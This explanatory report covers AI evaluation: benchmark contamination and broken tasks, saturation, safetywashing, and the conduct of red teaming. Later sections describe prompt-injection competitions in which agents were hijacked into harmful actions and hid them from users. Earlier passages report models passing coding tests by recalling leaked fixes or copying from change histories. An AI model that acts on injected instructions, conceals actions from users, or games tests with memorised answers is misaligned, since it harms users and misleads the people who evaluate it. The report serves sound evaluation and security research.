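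The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that a strong model found hard, and amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent. If the other tasks were sound, a model that worked only from the descriptions could score about 84 per cent at most. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, so the leading models were already close to that maximum.

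A model can pass a faulty task if it remembers the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning referred to a setting from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the task. GPT-5 knew the answers and could have given them away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some tasks in training, but OpenAI does not estimate how much this raised their scores.

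The two faults make each other worse. Once a model has solved most of the sound tasks, it can gain further points mainly on tasks that reward memorization, so those gains may reflect its training data more than its skill.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built by Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks. A program flagged 286 as suspicious. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken.

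Readers cannot tell from a high rate of broken tasks whether a benchmark score is too low or too high. The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of the 731 tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so this model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

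The third correction concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps mostly private. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a higher total after human checks, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42 per cent of the original 350.

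| Benchmark | Who built it | Who audited it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, from an earlier public set | OpenAI | At least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks faulty |
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | OpenAI | About 30% of 731 public tasks broken |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI | Epoch AI | Errors in 42% of 350 problems |

None of the auditors was a disinterested outsider. OpenAI competes on both coding benchmarks and gains if readers blame the test for its models' failures. But its findings also embarrassed it, because it had curated the first benchmark and recommended the second. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a user's independent audit of the whole set, which found that no one could fairly pass 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's estimate was higher, but it also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

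OpenAI has access to some FrontierMath problems, which also raises the question of whether that access improved its models' scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. If access had made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, about three of the eight would have come from the held-back group. This small sample gives no sign that access helped.

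Careful audits can repair faulty questions, but questions whose answers have leaked need to be replaced. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, suggest how much difference new questions can make. ExploitBench, the attack-building benchmark from the Kimi K3 assessment, uses known software flaws. Models' training data might have included descriptions of these flaws, so OpenAI also built a version using flaws from the previous three months. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

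| Model | ExploitBench | Version with flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

Astra scores about a quarter higher than its predecessor on the original benchmark, but succeeds seven times as often on recent flaws. Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop in scores on recent flaws, because those flaws may be harder. Whatever the cause, a risk manager who saw only the original scores would overestimate how well either model handles newly found flaws and underestimate how much Astra improved on its predecessor. The new version of the benchmark will also become outdated, and its scores won't be comparable with those of the next version.

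### Keeping the questions secret

Another way to prevent leaks is never to release the questions. NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme in July that takes this approach, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers give NIST an original dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. NIST tests the models in a sequestered environment, which keeps the data away from developers, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. It treats both data and models as controlled information.

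The programme is very small so far. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests and one example model, an open model from autumn 2025. The first test has 641 trials in which a model interprets measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. The second has 10,000 trials on images of variations in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 trials on recognising public-safety events in images. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests.

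None of these tests would help the company with its four risks. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a Q&A page, also warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. It suggests some generalisation might be possible once the programme has many datasets.

Outsiders can't check the questions in a private benchmark, such as CAISI's. A LessWrong user could audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and its errors remained until Epoch AI reviewed the problems itself. A private benchmark can therefore have a wrong answer key for years, even if none of its questions leak. NIST could reduce this risk by letting independent specialists inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing old questions after replacing them. The published plans don't mention either option.

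### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. As a working rule, Desai and colleagues excluded any benchmark where the normalised gap between the best and median models was below 0.05. Four of their 56 benchmarks fell below this threshold.

Models now saturate benchmarks quickly. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. QbitAI reports that Epoch AI has since declared the tier saturated.

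The first and last figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the tier's original 50 problems in between. If the scorer had rejected right answers to all 19, someone who solved every problem would have scored 62 per cent on the original set. The correction could therefore account for some of the rise, but far from all of it.

A near-perfect score on only 41 problems is an imprecise estimate of a model's accuracy. The Wilson interval for 40 correct answers runs from about 87 to almost 100 per cent, so two models could both get 40 right even if one would fail far more often on new problems of the same kind.

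A saturated test can hide large differences in ability. On GPQA-Diamond, six recent models in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6 and 96.0 per cent. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test, GPT-6 Astra scores 64.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scores 21.4, although only 3.4 points separate them on GPQA-Diamond.

A saturated test can still show that a model can do the tasks in it. For a dangerous capability, that is often the most important finding, because the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to help with such tasks. The test can also reveal damage to a model, such as when its score falls from 97 to 85 per cent after a developer compresses it. A test that is too easy for the best models may still distinguish between smaller ones, which most companies can afford to run.

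A benchmark is no longer useful as a trigger for expert testing once every new model would set it off. The usual remedy is a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 1,217 problems in the catalogue, 652 remain unsolved. The unsolved problems have no solutions to leak, but they also have no answer key, so someone has to check each proof. Success with open problems in mathematics also reveals little about how much a model would help a criminal.

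### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some safety benchmarks rise along with almost every other score. Ren and colleagues called attention to this in *Safetywashing* (2024). Their method was to compare dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with a measure of the same models' general capability. A common way to do this is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the models' ranks:

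*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on a safety benchmark, Σ*d*² is 2 and *ρ* is 0.9.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could train a larger model, do no safety work, and still report better safety scores. Ren and colleagues called the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing", and argued that safety research should concentrate on goals that are empirically separable from capability.

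Later results from Desai and colleagues support much of this with newer models and more kinds of test. Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation was strongly negative, so models that ranked higher on capability tended to rank lower on these benchmarks. Refusal and over-refusal were exceptions to the general pattern, which suggests that a safety test can measure more than capability.

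A benchmark score's correlation with capability is not always a defect. If a model that reads more carefully also gives fewer wrong medicine doses, patients are safer, even if safety work did not cause the improvement. The correlation becomes a problem when a developer cites the score as evidence that its safety work succeeded, or when a buyer uses the score to choose between two equally capable models. A benchmark that tracks only capability cannot help the buyer tell which of the two is safer.

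Comparing models of similar capability can help separate the effect of safety work from that of general ability. Suppose a model scores 86 per cent on a safety benchmark, up from 70 for the previous version. If other models of the same general ability average 84, the developer's safety work can explain only about two of the 16 points. That estimate depends on which models and capability tests evaluators choose for the comparison, so they may disagree about it. Desai and colleagues did not adjust their results for general ability, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

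### From test tasks to real work

A benchmark task is usually tidier than the job it represents. The tasks in the coding benchmarks came from discussions in which programmers asked each other questions, changed their minds and agreed on what to build. The model gets only the final description and cannot ask questions. This can make the test harder than the job, as when the model needs to use a function name that isn't in the description. It can also make the test easier, because someone has already found the fault, described it and separated it from other faults.

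Most benchmarks are further from real work than these. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10 per cent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7 per cent used at least some invented tasks, such as questions about a made-up conversation. Only 31.2 per cent of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. Readers of the rest have to guess how a score relates to performance at work.

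The best current models do much worse on tests modelled on jobs than on tests modelled on exams. These scores for GPT-6 Astra all come from OpenAI's own table:

| Test | Kind of task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 96.0% |
| Internal Database Migration Tasks | Work task set by OpenAI | 63.9% |
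| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% |
| Internal Data Science Tasks | Work task set by OpenAI | 40.9% |

On OpenAI's internal tasks, a model capable of research mathematics fails at routine data analysis more often than not. This comparison is limited because OpenAI does not describe the tasks in detail and their scoring may be stricter. The work-like tests are also benchmarks, so they don't measure what happens when a colleague checks the model's output or a customer misunderstands it.

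A low benchmark score can understate the risk of misuse. A model that fails most complete attacks in a test could still save a criminal weeks of work, because he can correct its mistakes and use it only for the steps where it helps. Uplift trials address this by measuring how well people perform when they use the model.

NIST is trying to measure systems in context with a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA 0.1). GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes three levels of testing for language models. Model testing checks whether a system performs as its developer claims. In red teaming, testers probe it for adversarial or malicious use, and in field testing, people use it in realistic scenarios. Experts annotate the results, and NIST combines their annotations with the testers' feedback in a tree of scores, which readers can follow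 from an overall figure down to a particular behaviour.

The bank with the chat assistant could learn things from a field test that no fixed set of questions would reveal, such as customers mistaking an example interest rate for an offer. The pilot does not certify products, and it covers harms that could occur in many sectors, including misinformation and flawed reasoning. NIST intends later versions to let an industry adjust the scores to its own tolerance for risk.

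However, field tests are slow and bad at detecting rare failures. If an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. Suppose testers hold 500 conversations with the bank's assistant and it never reveals another customer's details. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. With 100,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean 600 leaks. The bank would need either far more trials or testers who deliberately try to cause a leak.

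### What benchmarks still do well

Benchmarks remain the cheapest way to learn something about many models. Desai and colleagues' whole study took about 1,050 hours on a high-end chip, which comes to a little over $3,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, excluding any fees for closed models. The single expert red-team exercise in the earlier example cost $200,000.

Many faults also distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves. A wrong answer key, for example, usually lowers every model's score. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a listing of Epoch AI's posts. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an older project that had used different prompts. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks,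 though only three models appeared in both projects. It was 0.25 on four others, where small differences in format spoiled the automatic scoring. A company can therefore often use an imperfect benchmark to tell whether its new model is stronger than its last one, provided that it keeps the set-up the same and neither model has seen the answers. These faults matter much more when the company wants to know whether its model is safe, because that judgement depends on the score itself.

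Fixed questions also make it possible to correct mistakes. After repairing its answer key, Epoch AI could run older models on the new version and publish revised scores. An organisation can't repeat a red-team exercise as easily, because the testers know more than they did the first time and may try different attacks.

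## How red teaming is carried out

A red team, unlike a benchmark, can change its approach after each attempt, so its results depend heavily on who the testers are, what they can access and how much time they have.

### From war games to language models

The idea of having someone play the enemy is hundreds of years old, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces it to warfare and religion. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for a group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for one that represented the United States. Computer-security specialists later adopted the term "red team". In their field, a red team thinks like a particular adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could use, whereas penetration testers try to break into a particular system.

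When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. In October 2023, a US executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times.

The meaning of "red teaming" became vaguer as the term spread. Feffer and colleagues point out that the order's definition did not specify which harms a red team should look for, who should take part, what resources they need or how they should report their findings. They accept that red teaming is useful but argue that presenting it as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

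*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticizes today's exercises for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Military red teams also questioned whether a plan made sense. Testers at the bank could spend weeks trying to trick its chat assistant into revealing account details without asking whether the assistant needs to see them.

### Two jobs that need different versions of the model

AI red teaming is now used to find dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen, and to find ways that safeguards fail.

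Testers looking for a capability need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. They also need to test the safeguards on the finished version, with every filter switched on, because that is what an attacker will face. An exercise needs both versions to assess both the capability and the safeguards. For example, a developer that tests only the version with few safeguards may know that its model is dangerous but not how well the filters contain it.

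In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tested each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic reported concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well on tests of whether users could bypass their trained-in safeguards. These results apply more to the models than to the products, which also had the external safeguards.

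Barrett and colleagues recommend giving red teams an early version of a model, before further fine-tuning, and then repeating the exercise on the final version. Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, can introduce weaknesses that the first exercise could not have found.

### The steps of an exercise

Suppose the bank wants to know whether someone could get its assistant to reveal another customer's details. The table shows the exercise from start to finish.

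| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and harm model | The bank's list of risks and a description of the assistant | A page stating the version under test, the harm, who might cause it and what counts as a success |
| Recruitment | The harm model and a budget | Two security specialists, two fraud investigators and four ordinary customers |
| Access | The team's requests and the bank's security rules | A copy of the live assistant, connected to the accounts of invented customers |
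| Instructions | The harm model, legal limits and advice on testers' welfare | A written brief, with a person to call if something goes wrong |
| Probing | The brief, the test accounts and two weeks | Several hundred conversations |
| Recording | The conversations | A log with the aim, version, settings and full transcript of every attempt |
| Severity rating | The log and a rating scale | A ranked list of findings |
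| Repair and retest | The ranked list and the saved attempts | A changed assistant, and evidence of whether the changes work |

The first step has the most influence on the rest. Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including how much risk they will accept from the weakness they are looking for. If the bank decides this only after seeing the results, managers may be tempted to call a leak minor because it would be expensive to fix.

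Testers given a broad aim, such as finding any harmful behaviour, may still cover few kinds of harm. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time sometimes kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The bank would probably learn more from separate sessions on leaks, fraud and wrong advice.

Organisers also need to consider whether the team's resources match the adversary's. A fraudster might spend months attacking the assistant, but the bank's team has two weeks. The bank could make up some of the difference by showing the team how the assistant connects to customer accounts, which a fraudster would have to work out.

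The log should include failed attempts. Without them, nobody can tell later whether the team tried a method and failed or never thought of it.

Testers shouldn't be the only people who rate their own findings, since they may exaggerate a success that took them days. Raters should also judge how bad a result is separately from how hard it was to produce. For example, leaking a customer's full account history is serious and leaking only a first name is minor, whether any user can obtain the information or it takes an expert a week.

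After the repair, the team should repeat the saved attempts and try new variations, because a hurried fix may block only the exact wording in the report. The team should then ask ordinary questions to check that the assistant hasn't started refusing to tell customers their own balance.

Organisations differ widely in what they publish afterwards. Only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led to public examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those three produced a full public set of attacks. Secrecy is sometimes justified, especially where national security is involved. But the organisers usually didn't disclose what expert teams cost either, although that information would hardly help an attacker.

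### Four kinds of red team

An appendix to NIST's Generative AI Profile describes four kinds of red team. The last two columns of the table combine NIST's description with the findings of Feffer and colleagues and some inference from both.

| Kind | Who does the testing | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Large numbers of people who might use the product | Offensive, biased or confusing answers in everyday use | Harms that take expertise to produce or recognise |
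| Expert | Specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity | Detailed and usable help with something dangerous | Problems outside the specialists' field or experience |
| Combined | Members of the public, with experts who check or rewrite their prompts | A wide range of problems, with a better idea of which are serious | Dangers that require long expert work from the start |
| Human with AI | People working with a generative model | Many variations of a failure, at low cost | Failures that the scoring program does not recognise |

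NIST advises organisations to choose red teams that are diverse in background and discipline and understand the setting where people will use the system. For the bank, this might mean including someone who banks in a second language. NIST also recommends analysing the results further before basing decisions on them.

### A crowd of testers: Ganguli and colleagues

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic recruited 324 non-specialist crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. At every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to get a harmful reply, and gave Anthropic pairs of replies for training a model to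 score harmfulness. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The workers didn't know which model they were talking to. There were three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and four types:

| Type | Safeguard | How hard it was to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About the same as the plain model |
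| Rejection sampling | The system wrote 16 replies and showed the two that scored as least harmful | Hardest at any size, though often because it was evasive |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training that rewarded helpful and harmless replies | Harder as the model grew |

The result for the prompted model was surprising because Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that this safeguard worked well. Ganguli and colleagues think the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a person in conversation. If so, a safeguard can pass a benchmark and still give little protection against someone who adapts their attacks.

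The exercise also revealed problems with using a crowd. About 50 workers produced 80 per cent of the attacks. Anthropic paid most workers for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing the same sentence with a few words changed. The figure of 38,961 attacks therefore overstates how many different ideas the workers tried.

Workers and reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 transcripts, and Ganguli and colleagues compared their ratings with the original workers'. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Some workers asked for dangerous technical instructions, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers had the expertise to judge the answers.

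None of the attacks observed in the collection asked for malicious computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff also found a type of attack missing from the collection, in which the model is asked to play a character. This suggests that a large exercise can miss whole categories of harm.

### A model as the tester: Perez and colleagues

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried to automate the work of crowdworkers. They used one language model to write questions for another, a chatbot based on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text then flagged the bad answers.

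In the simplest version, the question-writing model received only the start of a list of questions to ask someone, and continued it. It produced 500,000 questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7 per cent, led to replies that the classifier flagged. Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model to get more offensive replies. In simplified form, the training maximised

(1 − *α*) × (reward for offensive replies) − *α* × (distance from the original question-writing model).

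The second term discourages the model from repeating one successful question instead of asking varied ones. When *α* was 0.3, more than 40 per cent of questions led to offensive replies, but 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible", so the model had mostly found the same failure repeatedly. When *α* was 0.4, its questions were about as varied and effective as those people had been paid to write for an earlier study.

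People and programs also tended to find different failures. In that earlier study, 36 per cent of the questions written by people were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of those generated by the simplest automated version. The program was therefore better at finding inoffensive questions that got offensive replies, which matters for users who aren't trying to provoke the chatbot.

The classifier's accuracy limits how reliable an automated exercise can be. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless replies, almost 5,000 of the 18,444 failures would be false alarms. People can remove those by reading the flagged replies. Missed failures are worse, because nobody reads the replies that the classifier passes.

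### Testing whole products

The models in both studies are several generations old, and companies now also red team finished products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes Microsoft's red teaming of more than 100 such products. The team uses one scheme to describe threats across many kinds of safety and security risk. It then imitates real attacks on the whole system, including the software around the model.

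This design is better suited to testing the link between the model and customer accounts, the main worry for a company like the bank, than to searching for dangerous capabilities. The figure of 100 products measures breadth, but a reader can't infer from it how hard the team tried on each product or how many weaknesses remain.

### How much access testers need

Testers' access can range from an ordinary user's account to a complete copy of the model. An intermediate option is a version without safeguards, but testers who can only send it questions can't see how it produces its answers.

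| Access | What testers can do | What they still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | Test the safeguards as an ordinary user meets them | Tell a refusal from a lack of ability |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | Look for dangerous capabilities directly | Examine the model's internal workings |
| Fine-tuning | Find out whether a little extra training brings out hidden abilities or removes refusals | See why the model changed |
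| Full access to the weights | Study the internal calculations and use them to search for failures | Learn how the developer chose its data and training methods |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. A developer can also let testers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers without giving them the weights.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model is not enough by itself for a rigorous audit. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions could also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

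Testers who have the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, which is much more efficient than guessing. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and internal test results. The bank's testers, for instance, would search for leaks more efficiently if they knew the supplier had trained the model on customer-service transcripts.

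*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least query access. Queries show how the system behaves, work with any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because a minimum need not be enough for every purpose. Queries are probably enough to test whether the bank's assistant leaks account details to customers, who can only send it queries, but they are not enough for a model that criminals might steal and retrain.

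Developers have two main reasons to restrict access. A leaked copy of the weights would let other people run the model without safeguards, and testers might pass trade secrets to a rival. Casper and colleagues propose to reduce these risks with remote access that prevents copying, secure rooms and legal agreements. They describe as unsubstantiated Google's claim, made while lobbying the EU in 2021, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code.

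Testers should state in their report what access they had to the model. A finding of no dangerous capability is much weaker evidence after a week of querying a model that refuses than after a month of fine-tuning it.

### Open weights and expert time

Deeper access matters most when a developer plans to publish the weights. Barrett and colleagues recommend that before release, red teams test whether further training would undo the model's safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can train it this way, and the developer can't recall the copies. If a few hours of training can remove the refusals, the developer should assume that some users will have a model without refusals.

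Barrett and colleagues also cite a rough estimate from Anthropic in 2023 that experts in the subject and in language models need to spend a combined "100+ hours" working closely with a model to understand its true capabilities in one field. Five experts could do this in about 20 hours each. A developer worried about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks would need at least 300 hours.

The figure is best treated as a minimum because models can now carry out much longer tasks than in 2023, and an expert may need a whole day to follow one such task. The type of expertise matters too. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could complete at least ten conversations an hour. At that pace, the 38,961 attacks would have taken up to about 3,900 hours, yet none requested malicious code. Barrett and colleagues warn that shallow red teaming can give false assurance, which could be worse than none if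 it persuades a developer to release a dangerous model.

### Testers from outside the company

A developer knows its own model best but has a financial reason not to find serious problems. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend hiring independent red-teaming organisations and keeping internal teams separate enough from development to be relatively unbiased. OpenAI, for example, used the non-profit METR while developing GPT-4.

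Some researchers probe public models for weaknesses without any agreement with the developer. This may break the terms of use, and the developer could close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take such action against people who act in good faith. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop that October called for this protection. Software security already has legal protections, reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. Barrett and colleagues also recommend safe harbours and bounties. However, a safe harbour doesn't provide deeper access, so these researchers would still see only the public version.

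Government evaluators can get more access to models and information than private red teams. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators could use weapons information that a private red team wouldn't have. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

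The arrangement is voluntary, so a developer could presumably withdraw if it expected a bad result. CAISI also had no permanent legal standing when it made the announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not released the text in September. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the tests are demanding.

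### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic says these evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). They could watch a model's training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, which would provide much of the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted. On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026).

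Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that standard. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit organisations, which would use their own money. This would avoid the problem of payment, but Anthropic would still control which evaluators get access.

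The main dispute since then has been about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in talks with some evaluators.

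Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. If Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, Anthropic could block an unwelcome report. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek approval over whole reports but removes confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts. This is better than a veto, but a reader still couldn't tell whether a cut protected a trade secret or hid a risk, and it may have done both.

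The companies are also considering having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both measures would protect secrets, but staff may speak less freely to evaluators with a colleague in the room, and evaluators under this restriction may depend more on the company they are assessing.

Staff may already be cautious about talking to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would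 announce the details within weeks. Those contracts will need to say clearly what employees may tell evaluators, because evaluators will learn little from staff who are afraid to talk.

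## What a red-team result can establish

Suppose one of the bank's testers gets the assistant to reveal another customer's balance, and a colleague confirms it from the transcript. The bank now knows that its assistant can leak customer data, even if other testers' attempts fail. If the team finds nothing in two weeks, the bank knows only that these testers did not find a leak with the methods and access they had.

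A confirmed failure doesn't establish how often an attack works, because a model's answers vary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. When the researchers later repeated some of the successful attacks on the same models, many didn't work every time.

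### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. The rate per attempt can differ greatly from the rate per goal. The table shows five rates for Claude Opus 4.5. The first three come from the competition and its follow-up. The other two come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

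| What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Competition attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had already beaten at least one of the 13 models, tried on Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Competition scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1% |
| Single "very strong" attacks that succeeded in the benchmark | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 100 benchmark attempts | 63% |

A company could honestly publish any of these figures. Two measures from the same test can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to its Mythos 5 model in a coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 per cent, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The rise may be due to chance.

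The rate also depends on what counts as harm. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment test, so its published rate was 8.5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. Gemini's rate was therefore 17 times Opus 4.5's with the concealment rule, but would have been about eight times Opus 4.5's without it. A bank whose assistant can move money would probably want the rate without the rule, because it loses the money even if the reply discloses the transfer.

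### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. It sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison.

The first condition for comparing two attack success rates is called conceptual coherence. Each measured rate estimates an underlying probability, and the two probabilities have to be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. For attacks, evaluators need to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from, and what resources the attacker has.

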